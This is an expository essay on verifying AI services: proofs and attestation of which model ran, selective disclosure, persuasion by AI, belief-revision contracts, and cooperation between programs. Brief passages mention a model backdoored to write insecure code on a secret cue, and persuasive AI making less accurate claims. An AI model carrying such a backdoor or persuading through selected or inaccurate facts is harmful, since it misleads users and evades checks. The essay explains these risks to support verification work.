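Test results can also become outdated. The company behind an agent can replace its model without changing the advertisement, so ten correct answers from last week may have come from a model that no longer does the work. Mittal would give every test result an expiry date and require a new test whenever the model changes. But customers cannot see which model is running, so they must either depend on the company to tell them about the change or keep including tasks whose answers they already know.

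## Proving which AI model ran

The company behind an AI agent can claim that an answer came from model M, unaltered, on your input. But it can save money by running a smaller model instead, or by quantizing M, which means storing its weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) with less precision.

The advertised name is weak evidence of which model ran. *the name is not the model* reports a test that sent the same 100 harmful requests to one Gemini name by two routes at the same time and found a large gap between the responses. The test was small and covered only one name, and 36 of the 100 decisions changed between runs. The text of the answers doesn't help much either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that statistical tests of a service's output take many queries and miss subtle model substitutions.

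A company can offer better evidence by letting someone repeat the computation, supplying a mathematical proof, or running model M on hardware that signs a statement about the software it is running.

### Repeating the computation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. A verifier who has M's weights, the prompt and the finished answer can run the whole text through M and check whether M would have picked each token in the answer. This is faster than writing the answer because M can process all the tokens at once.

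Rounding complicates the comparison because it makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1000 + 4 + 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1004 down to 1000 twice and gets 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up billions of products, and the order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the chip is handling.

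Most of the differences are tiny, but one can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores M picks, and M then continues from a different text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests of the same models on different types and numbers of chips. In those tests, reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens, and accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%.

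Engineers can remove the differences by forcing every chip to add in the same order. Software from Thinking Machines Lab does this for one type of chip at a time, and slows the main calculations by about 20%. Newer software also gives identical results across different types of chip. *EigenAI* (2026) depends on identical results because it has independent parties rerun a model and compare their outputs. If even one bit could differ by accident, nobody could tell from a mismatch whether someone had cheated.

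Other checks allow for rounding. Suppose the verifier's copy of M gives "large" a score of 12.31 and "big" a score of 12.30, and the company's answer has "big". Rounding could easily have reversed two scores that close, so the verifier accepts it. If "big" had scored only 9, rounding would be a poor explanation. One such token proves little, but a cheaper model will produce many. When answers involve random choices, *DiFR* (2025) has the company and the verifier use the same random numbers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that DiFR can distinguish a model from its 4-bit version and would rank the 4-bit output as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

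A check that tolerates small differences in the outputs also lets a provider cheat by skipping some of the computation. When a model reads a long text, it can ignore the earlier tokens that matter least to the next one. Song estimates that on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider could save at most 34% to 55% of the computation this way and still pass the check. The customer would get almost the same answer, so this is a milder fraud than switching models.

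The greater limitation is that the verifier needs M's weights, which many companies keep secret. An outside auditor could hold them, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor.

### Checking a few pieces

The customer can check an answer without a copy of M if the company first commits to the numbers used to compute it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses hash trees like the one in PCM's log. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, and for each answer it commits to all the intermediate numbers. It then reveals selected numbers, the weights that connect them and their inclusion proofs, so the customer can redo that part of the calculation. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, checking took 12, and the download was about 3.4 megabytes. But each check reveals some of the weights and can find errors only in the parts it covers.

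Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, work out how much a sample can miss. They divide the work of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, into 163 pieces. The verifier always checks the two pieces that connect to the prompt and the answer, and picks three of the other 161 at random. If a different model did all the work, every piece would be wrong and any sample would expose it. If only one of the 161 were wrong, the sample would include it 1.9% of the time. Thirty-seven independent audits of the same fault would have an even chance of finding it, and 160 would have a 95% chance.

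The company must also commit before it learns which pieces the verifier will pick. In the simplest version of Lim and Yong's protocol, a hash of the company's commitments determines the sample, so the company can try again in private until the sample misses the fault. In a test on the small model GPT-2, each try took 12.5 milliseconds. With one wrong piece in the 70B model, a cheat would need 1.02 tries on average. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that the verifier or a public source supply the randomness after the company has committed.

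### Proving the whole computation

A proof can cover all the pieces and, if it is zero-knowledge, keep the weights secret. The steps are:

1. The company publishes a commitment to M's weights.
2. For each answer, it commits to the intermediate numbers of the computation.
3. It proves that these numbers and the answer follow from the prompt and the committed weights.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

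Most of a model's computation is adding up products, which suits the sum-check protocol. The customer does not have to send challenges, because the company computes each one by hashing everything it has committed to so far.

This again lets a cheat retry in private, so the soundness error must be tiny. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts it at about one in 10³¹ for the system of the same name. A cheat who made a billion billion attempts would still have less than one chance in a trillion of succeeding.

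Solberg also had to stop provers from exploiting clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, so two different totals can look the same. Sable's limit is about two billion, and its rules keep every number in the computation too small to wrap around.

These proofs have become much faster. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, processes about 110 tokens a second with Llama 4 Maverick, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

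The table compares four recent systems. The first two prove the whole computation, and the last two prove only samples of it. SLP is Lim and Yong's system.

| System | Model | Hardware for proving | Proving | Proof size | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | one H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | about 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |
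| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| SLP | Llama-2-70B, 70 billion weights | server with 256 CPU threads and 2 TB of memory | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 pieces, at most 8 tokens | 4.3 MiB | 46 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights | one RTX 6000D GPU | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | 11 seconds |

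FlashProve reaches 110 tokens a second by handling 24 requests at once, so a customer would wait minutes for a proof, not the nine seconds or so implied by that rate. All the figures come from the systems' own developers, and others may find them hard to match. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) tested zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024, on a 32-layer model, for which a proof would have taken about 25 minutes. zkLLM's developers had reported 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) for a model with 13 billion weights, but the two tests used different versions of the software and different hardware.

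The company does not need a separate proof for each token, because one pass over the finished answer gives M's scores at every position. DiFR repeats an older estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, but that estimate is too high because it multiplies those 803 seconds by 2,000.

Proofs are still slow and expensive. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as its own software takes to compute the same tokens, and Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. That overhead may be acceptable for a safety audit but is high for everyday chat. Song suggests having the company commit to every answer and then prove a random 1% of them. A company that faked 300 answers would then have a 95% chance of being caught, but only a 1% chance if it faked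 a single important one.

### Which model the proof is about

Sable and FlashProve avoid rounding differences by replacing M with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the proof is about that version. According to Solberg, the top-ranked next token differs between FlashProve's whole-number model and the 16-bit model at 7% to 9% of positions. If such differences were independent, a 100-token answer would match throughout less than one time in a thousand. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 answers from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. An honest company therefore cannot add exact proofs to its present service without switching to the whole-number model.

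Customers may not lose much accuracy. Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics.

Song's system instead tolerates ordinary rounding differences and lets the company keep its usual software. But at the default settings, a company could get just under half of the computing work wrong and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch a company swapping out the whole model, and stricter settings require more computation. Song is the only author, and the largest complete test at the intended sampling strength used a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

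The proofs also differ in how much of an answer they cover. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request, though Anthropic's researchers found no measurable slowdown when they checked every token. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and does not cover random choices. An answer that the company cuts short still passes. Sable covers random choices and the rule for when to stop, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

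A customer also needs to know that the commitment was made from M's weights. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment if M's weights are public, but if they are secret, the company could commit to a poor model and call it M. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a model has the advertised size but many of its weights are zero or follow simple patterns, so it takes far less computation to run.

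Even so, proofs can show that two answers came from the same weights. If a safety tester receives proofs with M's answers and publishes the commitment, customers can check that their own answers come from the weights that were tested. They still have to trust the tester's judgement of M, but they no longer have to trust the company not to replace M afterwards.

Customers also have to trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol has its intended properties, and wrote a slow checker in Lean. Customers would normally use a faster one written in C++. The two checkers agreed on every test proof, but the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

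### A signed statement from the chip

Attestation avoids the cost of a proof by relying on a chip's manufacturer. The program runs in a protected area of the hardware, a trusted execution environment, whose memory the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. A customer checks it as follows:

1. When the protected area starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
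2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the program she expects.
4. If they match, she sends her prompt over an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.

A large model needs two such checks, one for the main processor and one for the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the attestation succeeds.

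The measurement covers what the machine loads when it starts, which may not include the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells attested AI services, therefore publishes a separate commitment to the weights, and its customers' software checks that the server uses those weights. The measurement is also only a hash, so the customer learns little from it unless somebody she trusts has read the program and confirmed that it produces that hash.

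Attestation adds far less overhead than a proof. Song cites measurements on an H100 GPU in which the protected mode lowered output by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with a single request. Much of the overhead comes from encrypting data moving between the processor and the GPU, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The company can keep using ordinary rounding, random choices and long texts, and the measured program can include a safety filter as well as the model.

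In return, the customer must trust the manufacturer's keys, chip design and firmware. In 2025, researchers with physical access to machines broke attestation's guarantees. This weakness matters because the company the customer wants to check often owns the machines or chooses who runs them. *Confidential LLM Inference* points out that an H100 does not encrypt its own memory, though NVIDIA's newer chips do. Attestation therefore protects well against a dishonest employee or a remote hacker, but less well against a company willing to physically tamper with its own servers.

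An AI agent also relies on many things outside the protected area. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) note in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that the agent's tools, stored memories and messages to other agents may all cross the boundary. If M runs exactly as promised but reads a false web page, the attestation will still be valid.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

Attested hardware can also act as a mediator. Suppose an inventor wants to sell an idea to an investor. The investor will not pay until he knows what the idea is, but once he knows, he can use it without paying. The inventor may therefore keep the important details to herself, and a sale that would have helped both may never happen. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962.

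*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that the inventor and the investor each send an AI agent to negotiate inside a trusted execution environment. Both parties first check the attestation to confirm that the program releases nothing without a deal. The inventor's agent then explains the whole idea to the investor's agent, and the two bargain. If they agree on a price, the program releases a binding agreement. If they don't, the investor's agent cannot tell him what it has learned. This lets the investor rely on his agent's judgement of the idea without getting a chance to take it.

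The name is a play on NDA (non-disclosure agreement), a contract in which the investor promises not to misuse what he hears. An inventor who relies on an NDA must notice a violation and prove it in court, whereas the attested program is meant to make the violation impossible.

In principle, the two could instead use multiparty computation, as the Danish farmers did, without having to trust any chip. But Forough and colleagues put the slowdown of such methods at 100 to 10,000 times, which is too much for a conversation between two large models.

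The hardware protects an idea only if breaking into it would cost the investor more than the idea is worth. If breaking in would cost 2 million dollars, an idea worth 500,000 dollars is safe, but one worth 10 million is worth stealing. *NDAI Agreements* shows that the inventor can still reveal part of the more valuable idea, and that both sides then do better than if she revealed nothing.

The agents can make mistakes too. The investor's agent might misread the idea, or the inventor's agent might talk it into offering ten times too much. *NDAI Agreements* therefore has the investor set a maximum price and the inventor a minimum. In its economic model, these limits preserve most of the gains from trade even when agents err. But this result is theoretical, and real agents may make mistakes that a price limit cannot fix. For example, an agent might buy an invention that does not work, because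 the hardware protects the inventor's description but does not test whether it is true.

The agents also need to know whether they are negotiating in a protected area. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) studies how they respond to evidence that they are. An agent that doubts the evidence may withhold details needed for the sale, while one that believes any message saying the area is protected could reveal the idea on an ordinary server.

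### Correct weights, wrong answer

Proof that M wrote an answer doesn't show that the answer is correct, and none of these methods tests whether M is competent, honest or safe. If M's developer trained it to favour certain products or to write insecure code when given a secret cue, a rerun would reproduce the bad answer, a proof would confirm that it came from M's weights, and a chip would sign the measurement of the program that produced it.

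The methods also apply only to the answers and machines that somebody checks. This matters for regulation because, according to Infobae, Anthropic suggests using FlashProve to support regulators who allow only approved models. A company could prove that an approved model wrote every answer its customers received while running an unapproved model for its own research. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the separate problem of how a computing cluster's operator can show that it ran no undeclared work on the cluster, but an inspector would still have to know that the cluster exists.

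## True evidence, chosen to mislead

Anyone who chooses which evidence to send can mislead without lying. For example, a company could prove what one of its computing clusters ran without mentioning a second cluster. Signatures, logs and proofs can show that an item is authentic, but not what the sender left out.

Suppose a product is useless, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. The seller runs 20 independent tests. The product fails all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it passes at least one with probability of about 64%. If it does, the seller sends the buyer a single passing report. The laboratory's signature is valid, the test took place as described, and its error rate really is 5%.

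How much the report should persuade the buyer depends on how many tests the seller ran, which the report doesn't mention. Suppose that before reading it she gave the product a 10% chance of working, that a working product always passes, and that the seller shows one passing result whenever he has one.

| Tests the seller ran | Chance that a useless product yields a pass to show | What the buyer should believe after seeing it |
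|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 69% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10% |

If she assumes that he ran one test when he ran 20, she will be 69% confident that the product works, when she should be only 15% confident. Asking for a second passing report would help, but a useless product still has about a 26% chance of passing at least two of 20 tests.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, from Read the Sequences, describes a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he doesn't have to tell everything he knows. If a buyer can't examine the box and add up all the signs herself, she has to consider what he would have said about an empty box.

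### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sceptical buyers can make sellers reveal even unfavourable evidence, an effect called unravelling. According to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), they argued that firms have an overriding incentive to disclose product quality because rational consumers will otherwise assume the worst.

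Suppose a product is worth 10, 20 or 30 dollars, with equal probability, and the seller has a certificate that states which. He can hide the certificate but can't forge one. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 20 dollars. A seller with a 30-dollar product would then show his certificate and get 30. Buyers would infer that a silent seller's product was worth 10 or 20, and would pay him only 15, so a seller with a 20-dollar product would show his certificate too. That would leave only the 10-dollar products, so silent sellers would get 10 dollars and gain nothing from their silence.

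Buyers learn the value of every product, even though every seller wants the highest price he can get. The defence adviser with a bias of 0.1 could convey only "low" or "high" through talk, but if he had documents that he could withhold but not forge, the same reasoning would reveal the exact figure.

Unravelling depends on several conditions. The buyer must know which way the seller wants to push her, so that she knows what "the worst" is. Disclosure must also be cheap. If showing a certificate cost 6 dollars, the seller of a 20-dollar product would get 14 dollars by showing it and 15 by staying silent, so he would stay silent. *Verification Required* (2026), which studies persuasion games between language models, includes a setting where the sender has more reason to omit information when disclosure costs more.

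The most demanding condition is that the buyer must know what evidence the seller has. Ronald Dye published a model in 1985 of what happens when she doesn't. Suppose only half of all sellers have a certificate, whatever their product is worth, and the others cannot prove that they have none. The silent sellers then include this half, whose products are worth 20 dollars on average, and the one-sixth of all sellers who are hiding a certificate for a 10-dollar product. Buyers will pay a silent seller

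(½ × 20 + ⅙ × 10) ÷ (½ + ⅙) = 17.50 dollars.

Sellers with certificates for 20 or 30 dollars still show them, but a seller with a certificate for 10 dollars now gets 17.50 by hiding it. Buyers don't lose on average, because silent sellers' products are worth an average of 17.50. The sellers who really have no certificate lose, because they get 17.50 for products worth 20.

The buyer who saw one passing report has this problem, because she doesn't know whether there are 19 others. If she knew that the seller had run 20 tests, she could count every missing report as a failure. For much the same reason, many medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before it starts. Sutherland asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would give readers similar information. Ghosh plans a rule requiring an agent that cites an event to send every record since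 that event, which would limit what the agent can leave out.

### Receivers who are not sceptical enough

Even a receiver who knows what evidence the sender has may draw the wrong conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which senders had private information and receivers had to act on what the senders chose to disclose. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling stopped partway.

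The senders had good reason to withhold information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* attributes this to receivers partly ignoring the link between what a sender knew and whether the sender disclosed it.

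Such a mistake costs the receiver money, unlike the uncertainty in Dye's model. Suppose every seller has a certificate and only those with 10-dollar products hide theirs, but buyers think a silent seller's product is worth 15 dollars and pay that much. They lose 5 dollars on every such purchase. Buyers can learn from this if they soon discover what they bought, but they will go on overpaying if they never find out.

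In later experiments, unravelling remained incomplete when receivers could consult one another or when the game had a more realistic setting. Some senders with middling information also made mistakes, and would have gained by disclosing it more often. Competition between senders, however, led to more disclosure and left receivers better off, although it did not make them more sceptical about silence.

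### Misleading a mathematician with valid proofs

By choosing what to show, a sender can also mislead a receiver that makes no mistakes in probability and sees only valid proofs. In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski (2018) considers a Bayesian reasoner that a computer could simulate and that updates its beliefs when it learns that a statement is a theorem. He calls such a reasoner "trollable" if someone who chooses the order of the theorems can drive its beliefs up or down as far and as often as they like, "despite only saying true things".

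Demski's earlier post, *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, shows how to mislead a reasoner with valid proofs. Suppose the reasoner thinks a statement A, which nobody has proved or disproved, is 50% likely. The supplier of proofs chooses a theorem B that he can prove but that the reasoner considers 50% likely whether or not A is true. He then proves the weaker theorem "if A, then B", which follows from B, without revealing that he can prove B itself.

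The table shows what happens to the reasoner's beliefs. The last column shows what would happen if the supplier then proved B as well.

| Possibility | At first | After "if A, then B" | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| A true, B false | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| A false, B true | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| A and B both false | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Total belief in A | 50% | 33% | 50% |

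The weaker theorem rules out one of the two ways A could be true and neither of the ways it could be false, so it halves the odds of A. Ten such theorems would reduce belief in A to about 0.1%, and the supplier could raise it again with theorems of the form "if A is false, then B".

In this example, the supplier misleads the reasoner by withholding the proof of B, which would undo the damage. The reasoner learns only which statement has a proof. Someone who read the proof of "if A, then B" might notice that it never uses A, though a zero-knowledge proof could hide this.

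The supplier never runs out of suitable theorems. No program can always finish and answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one. If the reasoner, assuming A, always put theorems above 50% and disprovable statements below it, a program could do this by computing the reasoner's probabilities. So the reasoner always rates some theorem at 50% or less.

A milder version of this happens to people. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in mathematics, implies that one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski notes that learning about this result, the Banach–Tarski paradox, may make someone less confident in the axiom.

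A reasoner could respond by taking the supplier's motives into account. Demski reports a discussion in which someone compared the problem to judging the colours in a ball pit when another person picks which balls to show. A reasoner that expects to see theorems chosen to discredit A doesn't need to change its mind when they arrive. Demski had not found a good way to model this. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* points out that the problem can also arise without an opponent, because a reasoner searching for proofs on its own might find them in an equally misleading order.

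### Eisenstat's remedy

Sam Eisenstat found a set of starting beliefs that prevents unlimited manipulation. The reasoner gives every possible statement a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It imagines a sequence of announced statements, each drawn at random according to these weights, skipping any that contradict earlier ones. It needs to detect only contradictions that follow from the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can always check. Its belief in a statement A is the probability that A appears in the sequence.

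When somebody proves a theorem, the reasoner treats it as Nature's next announcement. As long as the theorems it has seen don't settle A, however many there are, A could still be the next statement drawn. The probability of A therefore can't fall below A's weight, and for the same reason it can't rise above 1 minus the weight of "not A". If both weights are 1%, the probability of A stays between 1% and 99% until a proof settles A.

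The reasoner's beliefs also converge, and the order of the theorems doesn't affect their final values. This is because a large collection of statements, including A and "not A", carries nearly all of the weight. After enough theorems, the reasoner has seen every connection within this collection that it will ever see. A new theorem may connect A to a statement outside the collection, but Nature would almost certainly draw A or "not A" before that statement, so the theorem has almost no effect on the reasoner's belief in A.

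The protection is weak for most statements. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the weights have to add up to 1, so at most 100 statements can have a weight of 1% or more. A statement with a weight of one in a billion has a lower limit of one in a billion, and a supplier could mislead the reasoner badly about it for a long time before the reasoner's beliefs settled. The reasoner also never learns that the supplier is selective, so even after a long run of theorems against A, it still expects the next one to be a random draw.

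### Facts in large quantities

People who talk to an AI system about politics also receive facts that somebody else has selected. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

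Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. This is a correlation, and the estimate of its strength is very imprecise, but other changes that made models state more facts generally made them more persuasive too.

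The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims with the help of GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. But people may not have been persuaded by the false claims. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford notes that inaccuracy did not correlate with persuasion, and that telling models to disregard the truth did not make them more persuasive. He considers the results good news because they suggest people respond more to evidence and argument than to psychological tricks.

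This is more reassuring about lies than about selective evidence. The accuracy check asked whether each claim was true, so a model could get a perfect score while leaving out everything that favoured the other side. Participants also couldn't easily check the claims themselves. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts. Conversations averaged nine minutes across the experiments, and at that length this is about one claim every 20 seconds. A listener who accepts claims at that rate is mostly trusting the model.

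Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. In a second study, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place.

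| Comparison | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI against ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| AI against top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| AI against elite debaters | 4.6 |
| AI against elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length, against coached debaters | 0.0 |

The last comparison suggests that the AI's advantage comes from the length and speed of its replies. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead disappeared (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). They imposed both limits together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered more.

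The AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and these people are probably also less able to notice what a persuader has left out. The effects extended beyond opinions, as AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children in another of these experiments.

Participants heard from only one persuader in each conversation. Stafford points out that people outside an experiment, especially during an election, are likely to hear the other side too. An opponent can supply the omitted facts, much as an independent critic helped judges spot wrong solutions in the debate experiments. But if the number of facts affects how persuasive a case is, the opponent may need an equally fast AI.

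### A rule that admits only checked evidence

Another response is to let an agent change its beliefs only when it receives evidence that has been checked. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes this for groups of AI agents, which often give in to a confident majority. Each agent has a public contract, fixed in advance, that states which kinds of evidence permit which changes of belief. A separate program, the router, keeps the official record of the agent's beliefs. It checks the evidence in each incoming message, makes any change the contract prescribes and logs the evidence that justified it.

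In Alqithami's example, an agent is 60% sure that a news claim is true. Another agent writes, "Everyone agrees it is False", without evidence. The contract moves the first agent's belief a tenth of the way towards 50%, to 59%. Later the other agent sends a citation that passes the router's check and contradicts the claim. The contract then divides the odds that the claim is true by four, and the belief falls to 26.5%.

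Alqithami proves that messages without valid evidence can neither change which answer an agent favours nor make it more confident. The agent in the example would still lean very slightly towards "true" after hearing from a unanimous majority a thousand times. A single stubborn agent therefore could not convert the others by repeating itself. The guarantee requires a fixed list of possible answers and a router that works correctly. It also covers only the official record, so a language model's own reasoning may still shift towards the majority's answer.

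The guarantee has a drawback when the crowd is right. An agent with a wrong answer will keep it until someone sends evidence of a kind the contract accepts, even if another agent has clearly explained the mistake.

It also doesn't protect against genuine evidence that is sent selectively. If the other agent had ten valid citations on each side and sent only three that contradicted the claim, one per round, belief in the claim would fall from 60% to about 2%. The example contract is especially easy to exploit because one contradicting citation would lower the belief even if ten supporting ones arrived in the same message. A designer could write a contract that weighs both sides, or one that accepts a test result only together with the results of every other test on a public list, though the list would have to be complete.

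Valid evidence may also be false, irrelevant or out of date, so contracts need rules about how recent it must be and which question it must address. One design Alqithami suggests uses a language model to judge whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, and that model can be wrong.

Alqithami tested the method on 200 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. Agents under the contracts judged 53.0% of them correctly, compared with 49.0% for the baseline without contracts. The contracts changed 20 answers for the better and 12 for the worse. If each change had been equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so Alqithami calls the gain statistically inconclusive. A simpler method, which gave the model retrieved passages without the contracts, got 61.5% right.

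## Promises: programs that read each other, and locked deposits

A promise is harder to prove than a past event because the sender can still change its mind. A log can show that a seller delivered last month's order, but not that the seller will deliver the next one.

A sender can make a promise more believable in two main ways. It can show the receiver the program that will make the decision, which turns a claim about the future into a claim about code. Or it can lock up money or other assets on terms that make breaking the promise costly or impossible.

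### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Promises to cooperate did little for Charness's students in the prisoner's dilemma. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses a version with these payoffs, Ann's first:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Ben each get one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

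Suppose instead that Ann and Ben each submit a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If Ann and Ben both submit it, each gets 2. If Ben switches to any other program, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

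The arrangement is fragile. Critch points out that the two programs defect against each other if one copy has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. They also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

Ann's program could run Ben's to see what it does, but if Ben's program starts by running Ann's, neither ever finishes. To prevent this, Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that each program skip the simulation a small fraction of the time and cooperate. If the fraction is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. However, the program will also cooperate 5% of the time with a program that always defects.

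### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot. FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

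When FairBot meets another FairBot, the two cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch writes that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict this outcome without hints, and that all of them, himself included, were wrong at first. The cooperation follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a system of axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself.

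The theorem implies that a sound system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. A system that could prove this for every statement would also prove every false statement. The limit is surprising because the implication sounds like something any sensible system could prove about every statement.

The proof of the theorem uses a statement that refers to itself. Assume that the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".

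1. Logicians know how to construct a statement L that means "if L is provable, then S is true".
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. From this and L, it can prove S. So if L is provable, S is provable, and the system can carry out this reasoning too.
3. By assumption, if S is provable, then S is true. Together with step 2, this gives "if L is provable, then S is true".
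4. That is exactly what L means, so the system has just proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by L itself, S is true. The system has proved S.

For the two FairBots, let S be "both programs cooperate". If S were provable, Ann's program would find a proof that Ben's cooperates, so it would cooperate, and Ben's would do the same. Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, S is provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate without either having to go first.

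Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The programs don't have to be copies of each other, and can be written in different languages and even use somewhat different axioms. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator and gets the 3 points.

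### Programs that have to stop searching

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch's FairBot considers only proofs shorter than some limit, such as a million characters, and defects if it finds none. If the limit is too low, two of these programs defect against each other. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that they cooperate once the limit is high enough but does not guarantee that the search will be quick.

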